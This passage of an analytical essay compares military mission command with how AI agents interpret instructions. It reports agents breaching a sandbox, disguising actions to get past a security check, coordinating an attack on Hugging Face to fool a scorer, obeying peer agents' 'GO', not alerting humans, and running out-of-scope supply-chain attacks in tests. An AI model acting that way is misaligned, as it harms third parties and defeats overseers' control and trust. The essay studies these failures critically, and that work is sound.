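| Decisions scored | 32 | 3,471 for each agent |

Random guessing would get half the lottery choices right. The equivalent rate for a company in battle is unclear, but it must be far lower. The lottery choices also depended only on personal taste. The agent did not have to work out where the enemy was or avoid getting in a neighbour's way, tasks at which many of the officers failed.

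Neither experiment gave credit for asking a good question. The AI agent had to choose in every case. A company commander could say that he wanted more information, but Shattuck treated a refusal to act without it as a fault, which is reasonable when the enemy is about to attack. The traveller's agent is under no such pressure, and asking about the layover would take only a few seconds. To know when to ask, however, it would have to recognize when its guess is likely to be wrong, and a match rate does not measure that. Of two agents that are both right 71% of the time, one might be equally sure of every choice, while the other doubts exactly the choices it would get wrong and so could ask about those and act alone on the rest.

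## Commander's intent given to weapons and robots

A machine that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can stop and request human input, and the U.S. Department of Defense already requires something similar of its weapons. Under its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, weapons with autonomous functions must complete their attacks within limits of time, place and circumstance that are consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that cannot do so must break off the attack or get further input from its operator.

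A weapon can comply with a commander's intent without understanding it. Before launch, its designers and operators can interpret that intent and turn it into a search area, a list of target types and a time limit, which the weapon then applies literally. If they choose these limits badly, the weapon can stay within them and still defeat the commander's purpose.

### What counts as autonomous

The Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the Israeli Harpy drone arguably met the first definition in the early 1990s, because it could find and destroy enemy radars by itself. The drone could do this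 without any information about the purpose of destroying them.

Britain defined autonomy much more strictly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) describes an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction." Such a system uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to bring about a desired state. It can choose between courses of action without depending on human oversight. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. A system that follows a predefined set of rules is only automated, even if its manufacturer calls it autonomous.

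This definition comes close to describing an officer under mission command. The ministry said Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, and that they were unlikely to exist for many years, if at all. This position was easy to maintain because the definition was so demanding that even a weapon like the Harpy would probably have counted as automated.

Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told a parliamentary committee that the bar was possibly unattainable and that the wording differed from other states' definitions. The campaign group Article 36 noted that the UK Ministry of Defence had acknowledged the difference. The ministry has since withdrawn the publication and lists *UK Air Power* as its successor. In the *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee*, ministers also declined to adopt any official definition of autonomous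 weapons "at this time".

The parliamentary research office POST cites a definition from the government's defence laboratory that drops intent. The definition requires only that a system use AI to determine its own course of action by making its own decisions. The change is sensible, because regulators can see whether a weapon picks its own targets but have no agreed test of whether it understands intent. However, the British definition no longer covers the ability to understand intent, which mission command depends on.

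On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the American directive. According to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026), his memorandum also called for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, worried that a rapid revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment over the use of force. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a replacement. A new version could keep the clause on intentions but weaken it by reducing testing, because without testing nobody knows whether a weapon will stay within its limits.

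### From human control to human command

A robot whose task is longer and more varied than a single attack needs fuller instructions. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose giving those instructions in the form of mission command.

Hepworth and colleagues start from the distinction between command and control in Australian doctrine. A commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and his work is to decide and to lead. Control is narrower and concerns how others carry out his orders. People who want to restrict autonomous weapons usually ask for "meaningful human control", which Hepworth and colleagues define as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Hepworth's group would have a human keep command and leave much of the control to the machine, within the commander's intent.

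Their reasons are military. Constant supervision needs a radio link, which the enemy can jam, and it slows the machine to its supervisor's pace. They add that commanders do not constantly supervise their human subordinates either.

The two ideas are closer than they sound. The UK Ministry of Defence's policy, *JSP 936 Part 1*, relies on meaningful human control but lets human involvement vary with the context. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that control need not mean steering the machine. The main disagreement is over what a machine may do when nobody can intervene.

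### The casualty and the fallen tree

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their answer with a fictional evacuation. A soldier is unconscious after an attack and needs surgery at once. Anti-aircraft weapons make a helicopter too dangerous, so the commander chooses an uncrewed ground vehicle certified for such missions. He tells it aloud that he wants the soldier delivered to surgical care, and gives it priorities and limits.

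The vehicle offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy is most likely to see the vehicle and may direct more fire at the unit. Another runs under trees, but debris often blocks it. The last is well hidden but steep and slow, and could drain the vehicle's power.

The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits. If leaving the route would add more than 5% to the expected travel time, it must notify him with a recommendation. It then briefs the mission back to him.

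On the way, the dry track throws up more dust than expected. The vehicle slows down, adding 2–3% to the journey, and sends a short report. Then it comes to a fallen tree. A detour would add 7%, so it messages the commander, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a radio dead zone. It sends a second message saying that it is going ahead, and takes the detour. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway through the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

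Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and it fits the American rule well. The vehicle met something unforeseen, could not reach its commander, acted to serve his purpose and reported. The detour would probably pass the stricter German test too. But the vehicle had very little to decide, because the difference between 5% and 7% on a one-hour journey is 72 seconds.

The order is also unclear in two places. The commander told the vehicle to notify him, so on a literal reading it could have taken the detour without waiting for an answer, but Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5% as the limit of its authority. The commander also didn't say whether the earlier delay of 2–3% counts towards that limit. An officer would settle such points by common sense, but for a machine, somebody must either settle them in advance or trust the machine to guess.

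The case would have been much harder if the tree had forced the vehicle into the open while the soldier's condition was getting worse. The commander wanted to save the soldier's life and to protect the rest of the unit through concealment, and the vehicle would have had to decide which mattered more. In the published story, the soldier stays stable, so the vehicle doesn't have to make that choice.

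It also matters that the vehicle is an ambulance, which carries on when it loses contact. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot keep to its commander's intentions and cannot reach its operator must break off the engagement. Hepworth and colleagues say their approach extends to every AI-enabled system in the military, but someone who approves of an ambulance driving on without contact may still want a drone that is hunting tanks to turn back.

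### Which principles a machine can meet

R. J. Bunker rated machines against the U.S. Army's principles of mission command in 2020. Hepworth and colleagues report his ratings and revise them, leaving out competence, which he thought a machine could have:

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues | Reason for the revised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A machine cannot trust its commander |
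| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | It can hold a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | It can plan within the objectives and constraints it receives |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | An order can set a goal and limits without a method |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | The vehicle found a detour that nobody had programmed |
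| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

Hepworth and colleagues base the revisions on recent advances in AI and on the story of the ambulance. The story is poor evidence, because they wrote it themselves and decided that the vehicle would interpret its orders correctly. It shows what mission command with a robot might look like, but not that any robot can do it. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only on the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". That is hard to reconcile with a "yes" for shared understanding.

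It may matter less than it seems that a machine cannot trust its commander. An officer needs that trust partly because he risks his career when he departs from an order and wants to know that an honest mistake will not ruin him. A machine has no career to risk. The commander's trust in the machine matters more, and it can easily be based on a misreading of the machine's behaviour. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere. The soldiers treat it like a loyal dog, but a quirk in its training has merely taught it to favour a familiar beacon.

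Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment, so someone is always responsible. The Pentagon similarly placed responsibility with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself", in a statement that appears in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

This settles who is responsible in principle, but it can be hard to apply. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen from the air 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt them one by one and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target should answer for it. If human pilots had chosen to continue, investigators could also question them, as the German army questioned Hentsch, and a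 court could punish them. Investigators might recover a log of the drones' decision, but a court would have no pilot to punish.

Bunker and Hepworth and colleagues agree that a machine can accept risk, and this is the rating I would trust least.

A machine can estimate that a route carries a 10% chance of detection, but accepting that risk means deciding that the soldier's chance of survival justifies it. In the story, the commander makes that decision when he picks the route, and the vehicle loses nothing if the soldier dies.

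### Goals that emerge during the fight

Kenneth Payne's *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* raised a more basic difficulty in 2015. Payne accepted that a commander could build goals and rules of engagement into a machine, but doubted that the commander would know his own goals well enough beforehand, including how hard the machine should fight and how much violence the goal was worth. People often discover what they want, and what they will accept to get it, only as events unfold.

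Payne worried about machines that act too quickly for a commander to form a new goal and pass it on. During the American advance into Baghdad in 2003, General Wallace had a few hours to decide whether he wanted to hold the city centre, a question he faced only once Perkins's tanks were there and Perkins asked to stay.

Human subordinates also run into situations that the intent does not cover, but a fast machine may run into them far more often. Suppose that one decision in a thousand falls outside what the commander foresaw. A captain who makes 20 decisions a day would face such a case about once in 50 days. A system that makes a thousand decisions a minute would face one every minute, and no commander could answer that many requests for guidance. These figures are invented, and the true rate may be much lower because most of a machine's decisions are small and repetitive.

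Payne saw that a human could give guidance before the machine acts, though this would slow it down. The delay is sometimes worthwhile, since losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people. But he thought pausing was a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines do not wait. He still opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, because he expected rivals not to cooperate and thought the technology was changing too fast for enforceable definitions. This argument is about competition and does not resolve his own objection.

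### Speed and judgment

Payne credited machines with speed, precision, endurance and freedom from many human biases. The claim about bias concerns judgment, and he gave no evidence for it in the essay; being faster than a commander does not make a machine better at knowing what the commander would want.

Speed alone can sometimes justify delegation. If a ship has eight seconds to stop a missile, it may be right to let its automated defences act without the captain's approval, even if his judgment is better, because he cannot decide in that time. This reasoning applies only when delay would do more harm than a worse choice, so it does not justify letting a machine choose next week's targets.

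The Pentagon's recent targeting doctrine emphasizes speed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, a revision approved in April 2026 describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor it. The revision suggests that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads U.S. Special Operations Command, was concerned with judgment, and said that humans must be confident AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", the Associated Press reported.

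The ambulance in the story acted alone because it had seen the tree when its commander had not, and because the radio had failed. It didn't need to be faster or wiser than he was, and it was neither. Armies have always trusted captains because they can see what their commanders can't and may lose contact with them, but those reasons don't show whether a machine can replace a captain.

### Building intent into the system

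One response to Payne is to build the commander's intent into the machine, so that it shapes every decision. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University propose this in *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026). They think human approval of each strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. The person approving the strike then has few options left, somewhat like the Japanese cabinet after its troops had crossed the border.

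They borrow their method from signal processing. A(f) represents the machine's behaviour, sorted by how often each part of it changes. Slowly changing parts include the commander's intent and policy limits, and rapidly changing parts are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, and the result is S(f), what the machine actually does. If this works like an ordinary filter, then:

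S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

For instance, a weight of 1 would leave the long-term objective at full strength, while a weight of 0.2 would cut a rapid reaction to a fifth of its strength.

How often a behaviour changes is weak evidence of whether it serves the commander. Breaking off an attack because a child has appeared is a rapid reaction, and it may be exactly what the commander wants. Annett and Giordano allow the weights to change with context, but then somebody must specify in advance which contexts matter, which Payne doubted anyone could do. They report no trial of the method, and the caption to their diagram defines S(f) differently, as the supervisory constraints.

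They also move authority from the commander in the field to whoever designs and calibrates the system. Under American doctrine a commander may not delegate his intent, but an engineer who sets the weights has in effect written part of it. Hepworth and colleagues leave more of that work to the commander, who states his intent for each mission and discusses the options with the machine. They still need a way to translate his words into a form the machine can process. S. K. Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, suggested modelling instructions on those that patients leave for their doctors, though these can also fail to cover the illness a patient gets.

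### Testing for initiative

Someone must check that the machine follows the commander's intent, however the commander conveys it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines 240 testing practices, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO. It focuses on AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps, use tools and may remember earlier work. In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a network of such agents that would scan its intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

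Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions behind the usual tests and argue that agents weaken all of them. One is that the objective stays fixed during the test. In their example, an agent coordinates several levels of command and may reorder priorities during a campaign because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent. Either way, the commander sees the same new priorities, and the lower levels start changing their tasks to match. Testers have no standard measure for telling the two causes apart.

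Another assumption is that test results stay valid until someone formally changes the system. But an agent with a memory can change without new software. The ambulance in Hepworth and colleagues' story reviews each mission to improve its performance, so after a few journeys it may no longer behave as it did when it passed certification.

Richard and colleagues did not test any agents. They inferred most of the weaknesses from published methods, and secret programmes may have dealt with some of them. They conclude that testers cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave well, but could, with mature methods, support narrower ones, such as that it stays within a defined mission or that the software blocks certain actions. Some evidence can come only from use, so commanders would have to keep deciding whether the system should remain in service.

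Testers can give copies of an agent the same situation with different statements of intent and see whether its plan changes. Kleist could not test Guderian this way, because no one could rerun May 1940 with a different order to see whether Guderian would still have driven for the Channel. Testers would need many runs, because an agent can respond differently to identical inputs, and the copies would need the same memory as the agent in service. If the plan stayed the same even when the intent ruled it out, the agent was not following the intent.

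## Instructions and their limits for AI agents

Testers can find out whether an agent's plan depends on its orders, but somebody must first decide how the agent should interpret them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their answers in the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describe how each company wants its models to behave. An officer reads a manual and then chooses whether to follow it, whereas the two companies use these texts in training to shape what their models tend to do, and can only test afterwards how far they have succeeded.

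### OpenAI's chain of command

An OpenAI model takes instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on it, and from the people who use those products. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. For example, no user can override the safety rule against helping someone make a bomb. Text that the model comes across while working, such as a web page, has no authority of its own.

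Armies avoid many of these conflicts by passing orders down through one superior at a time. A model may have instructions from all three at once, so it needs a ranking. The reference to spirit rules out the kind of compliance Guderian practised at Soize, where he kept his command post in place and laid a cable from it.

For longer tasks, the Model Spec has a scope of autonomy, which sets out which intermediate goals the model may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must report or wait for approval. The scope also has a time limit, after which the model must stop unless the user renews its authority. The model should consider what the user wants in the long run, but it must not pursue goals that the user has not directly stated. Hitler listened to Guderian's plan for reaching the Channel and did not object, but under this standard Guderian would have needed Hitler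 to state that goal directly.

### Anthropic's preference for reasons

Anthropic relies less on rules and more on Claude understanding why it should behave in certain ways, because a model that has only memorized rules may apply them badly in a situation nobody foresaw. Anthropic concedes that rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, and it keeps a few absolute ones, called hard constraints, for especially dangerous behaviour. The argument for commander's intent is similar and includes a comparable exception for nuclear weapons.

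In the constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want a new argument. Claude should also ask when a request is truly ambiguous and avoid assuming too much about what a person "really" wants, which excludes most uses of the idealized reading.

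Claude has more freedom to refuse than a soldier does. It may decline work it finds seriously wrong, even if the work is legal, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people it works for. It should also stop when Anthropic legitimately tells it to, and say so if it disagrees. Refusing usually leaves things as they were, and somebody else can still do the work, whereas an agent that substitutes its own plan may leave its principal with a new situation to deal with.

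The two developers' rules compare with American doctrine as follows:

| | U.S. Army | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose intent counts | The commander's, within that of the commander two levels up | That of the highest-ranking instruction that applies | That of the person asking, within limits set by Anthropic and the business deploying Claude |
| What the subordinate may not decide | The aim, the rules of engagement, nuclear use | Safety rules and the limits of the agreed scope | Hard constraints and whether humans may oversee or stop it |
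| When to report | Before acting if there is time, otherwise afterwards | At the points set in the scope | Before a harmful or irreversible step, if possible |
| What to do in doubt | Act within the intent | Ask, or make a reasonable assumption and limit side effects | Ask, or take the more cautious course |

The Army and Anthropic differ most on what to do when instructions leave room for doubt. The Army would rather have a captain act than wait, because the enemy will use the delay. An agent booking a flight or testing software seldom has an enemy, so it loses little by stopping to ask. Anthropic recognizes, though, that constant questions would make an agent useless. It suggests that Claude continue with other parts of the task while it waits for an answer, or choose steps that a person can easily undo.

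In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critic of an earlier version of the spec accepts that a model has to follow the spirit of its instructions, but doubts that "do what I mean" will keep working as models become more capable. He worries that a capable enough model could reason from the spirit of a rule to conclusions the rule's writers would reject. Most of the agents that exceeded their instructions in 2026 did so in less subtle ways.

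### Posting to the wrong place

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described trouble with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. Researchers had set it to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a significant improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions and submitted the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

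This conflict is easy to resolve under the Model Spec's ranking, because the researchers' instruction outranked the contest's. OpenAI partly explains the mistake with its finding that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember also kept them better behaved. If the model had forgotten the instruction about Slack, going to GitHub was an honest error about what its principals wanted.

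That does not explain why the model then spent an hour finding a way through its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. An agent that has forgotten its instructions can still recognize that such a block is deliberate, so the model probably went wrong twice, first by losing track of an instruction and then by ignoring a limit. The first error is uncertain because OpenAI does not quote the model's reasoning about Slack.

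OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cited it. Like the Japanese cabinet in 1931, OpenAI could disown the act but could not reverse its effects.

In a clearer case from the same account, a model set to solve a problem noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to get hold of them. When a security check stopped it, the model disguised what it was doing to get past the check, and said openly that this was its purpose, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Such candour helps a supervisor who is watching, but it did not make the step permissible, just as Guderian did not gain permission for his pursuit by announcing it over the radio.

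OpenAI suspended access to the model, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause it. It then restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything the monitor missed to be minor. In one of these minor cases, the model had no good reason to search through other machines, but it did so and tried to enter some belonging to other employees.

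### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July, the date of that account, OpenAI's investigators connected agents from its security tests to an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had been working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a particular piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to measure what they could do, and had meant to isolate most of them from one another and from the internet.

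METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

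The reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked does not support early reports that suggested they took their instructions too literally. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating and that they were just completing a task. But one agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

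The agents expected to be penalized for taking shortcuts, which is even better evidence that they understood their orders. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the benchmark's published description and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, and would fail them if they had not. An agent that expects to fail for taking a shortcut knows that it was not supposed to take one. Much of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. This gained them nothing, because OpenAI had never switched on that check.

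OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more weight to agents looking for answers online. METR's scan of the transcripts found that around 60% of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer or obtain its code, and around 30% wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Both groups were trying to get a passing score for a skill they had not shown, which defeated the purpose of the test.

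Some agents drifted further and joined projects that could not help with their own tasks. A few gave up any chance of passing so that the others could learn about the scorer. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." By then its work was not serving OpenAI's purpose or directly helping its own score.

### Orders from other agents

OpenAI describes an agent that paused after deciding it should not harm real systems outside the exercise. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. Under the Model Spec's ranking, the message had no more authority than a web page. The soldiers who attacked the barracks at Mukden made a similar mistake when they obeyed Itagaki without knowing whether he spoke for his general, although their order did come from a real officer.

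The agents developed conventions for holding back, vetoing and approving one another's plans, and often followed them. When one agent proposed writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as an attempt to manipulate a real person outside the exercise, and the first accepted the veto. So the agents could respect a limit, but they usually consulted each other about it when they should have consulted a human.

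No agent alerted a human, and METR found only three to six that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it and did not look for one. Under American doctrine, an officer who departs from his orders must report as soon as he can, which gives his commander a chance to stop him. OpenAI had other warnings. One of its teams noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its importance.

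A few agents refused to take part. One wrote, after seeing what the others were doing, "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." Most of the agents that carried on could understand their instructions as well as those that refused. A typical justification ended, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

### Why they did not stop

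The remark about impossible tasks was often true. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. METR says that many of the agents had received, by accident, a task with no legitimate solution. Those agents should have reported that the task had no legitimate solution and stopped.

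OpenAI believes training had made this less likely. During one of the training runs behind the main model, attempts to find hidden files or probe the limits of the environment became more common, and the training then reinforced them. The Japanese army similarly encouraged unauthorized action by promoting officers who took it, although OpenAI did so unintentionally. The training also resembles the German rule that treated inaction as worse than a mistake, because an agent that gets no credit for stopping has a reason to try something else.

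In August, OpenAI announced that it is changing its training to reward models for recognizing a broken task and then asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents that have no right to give them. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI announced much stronger isolation and monitoring at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any improvement comes from better judgment.

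### How far the record can be trusted

A year earlier, METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had reached much the same conclusion about milder cheating, that models knew it went against users' intentions and did it anyway. The finding about Hugging Face is therefore unsurprising, though it has several weaknesses.

METR's account depends on what the agents wrote in their reasoning, which may not be what caused them to act. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used AI models to read most of them. One of these models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the inquiry, put its share of the activity at about 5% (Greenblatt, 2026). To judge whether agents knew they were exceeding their task, METR scanned samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates and questions for the inquiry and could remove non-public information,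 although METR says the report notes any important cuts.

The incident is also weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would experience. In a later test, OpenAI found that agents were over 100 times less likely to attack the infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of the public version of ChatGPT. That is reassuring about ChatGPT, but it suggests that the models' restraint depended heavily on the setup they ran in.

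### Unclear boundaries

Honest misunderstanding is more plausible in other cases from that summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed in August that agents had exceeded their authorization during one of its cyber tests. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. AISI had also given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It intended them to attack only the simulated networks, but a literal reader could think it debatable whether systems on neither list were off limits. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another company's models.

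In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during security tests, because a setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models may have taken real systems for part of the exercise. If so, they acted on a false picture of their situation, as Kameke did at Spicheren. Establishing that would require evidence of what the models believed at the time, which the faulty connection alone does not provide.

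### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, before its release. Some of the test runs ended in a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack against targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. The tests took place in a simulation, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off.

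AISI then rewrote the instructions to expressly limit the test to a list of local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. The first instructions may have been unclear, so misreading could account for part of the 29.2%, but it does not explain well why the attacks continued after the rewrite. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, Astra justified some of its actions by claiming that they were harmless or that nobody had forbidden them. The second justification treats a list of what is allowed as a list of what is banned.

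Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The reply was about as vague as List's permission for a "reconnaissance in force", and Astra used it in a similar way. A person who sets up a standing answer like this in effect gives the agent back a decision it was supposed to leave to them. But the answer did not change the scope, and an agent that suspects nobody has read its question has no good reason to think anyone agreed.

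By contrast, OpenAI said at Astra's launch that the model was better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. It had built a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gives an agent a difficult or impossible task. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, without the safeguards customers get, went out of bounds in 48.2% of runs, and Astra in none. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI also found that Astra triggered about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes the launch announcement for leaving out less flattering independent findings, although OpenAI did describe some in a longer technical document.

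Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI had spent the summer training its models against the behaviour seen in July, so Astra may have learned to handle that situation without learning the general rule, just as a captain punished for crossing one boundary may still cross another. Astra may also have recognized one or both tests as artificial. AISI names this as the main limitation of its results, and OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its own. A model that thinks it is in a test might attack more freely than it would outside one, or behave better because it suspects that somebody is watching.

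### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Without seeing the tests, nobody outside the company can say whether the model misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them. The difference hardly mattered to the decision to hold it back, just as a general who doubts an officer can keep him from a command without first working out why he exceeds his orders.

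OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two weeks before AISI published its next results, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The company said the public version had stricter protections against dangerous requests for hacking help. Those protections deal with users who want to do harm, which is a different problem from an agent that exceeds a harmless request.

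*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's December results on whether AI models could take over a well-defended simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, typically taking 15.4 and 42.6 hours respectively, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A fault in the network gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. They broke no instruction by using it, because AISI had given them only an objective. For the same reason, the test could not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would have kept to a limit if given one.

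## Commanding an AI far more capable than its commander

OpenAI's researchers could see afterwards that their agents had been wrong to attack Hugging Face. A system far more capable than its commander poses a harder problem, because it will often be right when it departs from an order, and the commander may be unable to tell when it is wrong.

### A robot that learns what its owner wants

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a robot, meaning any autonomous system, that can disobey. A human and a robot share a goal, but only the human knows what it is. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The human sometimes orders the wrong action. The robot can infer the goal from the orders it has seen.

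A formula describes the human's mistakes. If action a is worth Q(a), then

P(human orders a) = e^(Q(a)/β) ÷ (the sum of e^(Q/β) over all possible actions)

The parameter β measures how error-prone the human is. When β is close to zero, he almost always orders the best action, and when it is very large, he orders at random.

Milli and colleagues then define two quantities. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. Autonomy advantage is the extra value the robot can expect to achieve over following it:

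obedience = P(robot's action = human's order)

autonomy advantage = E[value of the robot's action − value of the human's order]

Here E is the average over the situations that might come up. A robot that always obeys has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of zero, so a robot must sometimes disobey to do better than the human's orders. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it does better if the human ever makes mistakes.

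The paper's central result is that if the robot's estimate converges on the true goal as orders accumulate, its obedience converges on the probability that the human's order was the best action. In the limit, the robot obeys only when it would have done the same thing without the order.

A small example shows how low obedience can fall. Suppose one action is worth 1, the others are worth nothing, and β is 2. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65 and e^0 is 1, a human choosing between two actions orders the best one with probability 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 1), or 62%. With ten actions, the probability is 1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 9), or 15%. A robot that knows the goal always takes the best action, so these are also the rates at which it obeys. Its autonomy advantage is 0.38 with two actions and 0.85 with ten.

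With ten actions, this human does little better than someone choosing at random. The same formula gives very different results for a more careful one:

| Possible actions | Obedience when β = 2 | Obedience when β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 99% |
| 10 | 15% | 94% |
| 100 | 2% | 60% |

The robot behaves the same way throughout the table, and only the quality of the orders changes. A more capable system can usually do more things, so its commander has to choose among more options, many of which he understands poorly. The system would then obey even a careful commander less often.

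One version of the robot assumes whichever goal makes the orders so far most likely. It follows the first order whenever some possible goal would make that order the best choice, and no other robot that acts on an estimate of the goal is more obedient at that stage. Markham similarly looked for a plan that would make sense of Tryon's signal. Obedience then declines as the robot learns. The robot learns more slowly from an error-prone human, whose orders are poorer evidence of the goal, but it eventually has more to gain by overruling him.

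### When the robot has the goal wrong

The model favors the robot by assuming that the human knows exactly what he wants, which Payne doubted of real commanders. The robot also needs a complete list of the things the human might care about, which Milli and colleagues call features. They ran simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features to see what happens when the list is wrong.

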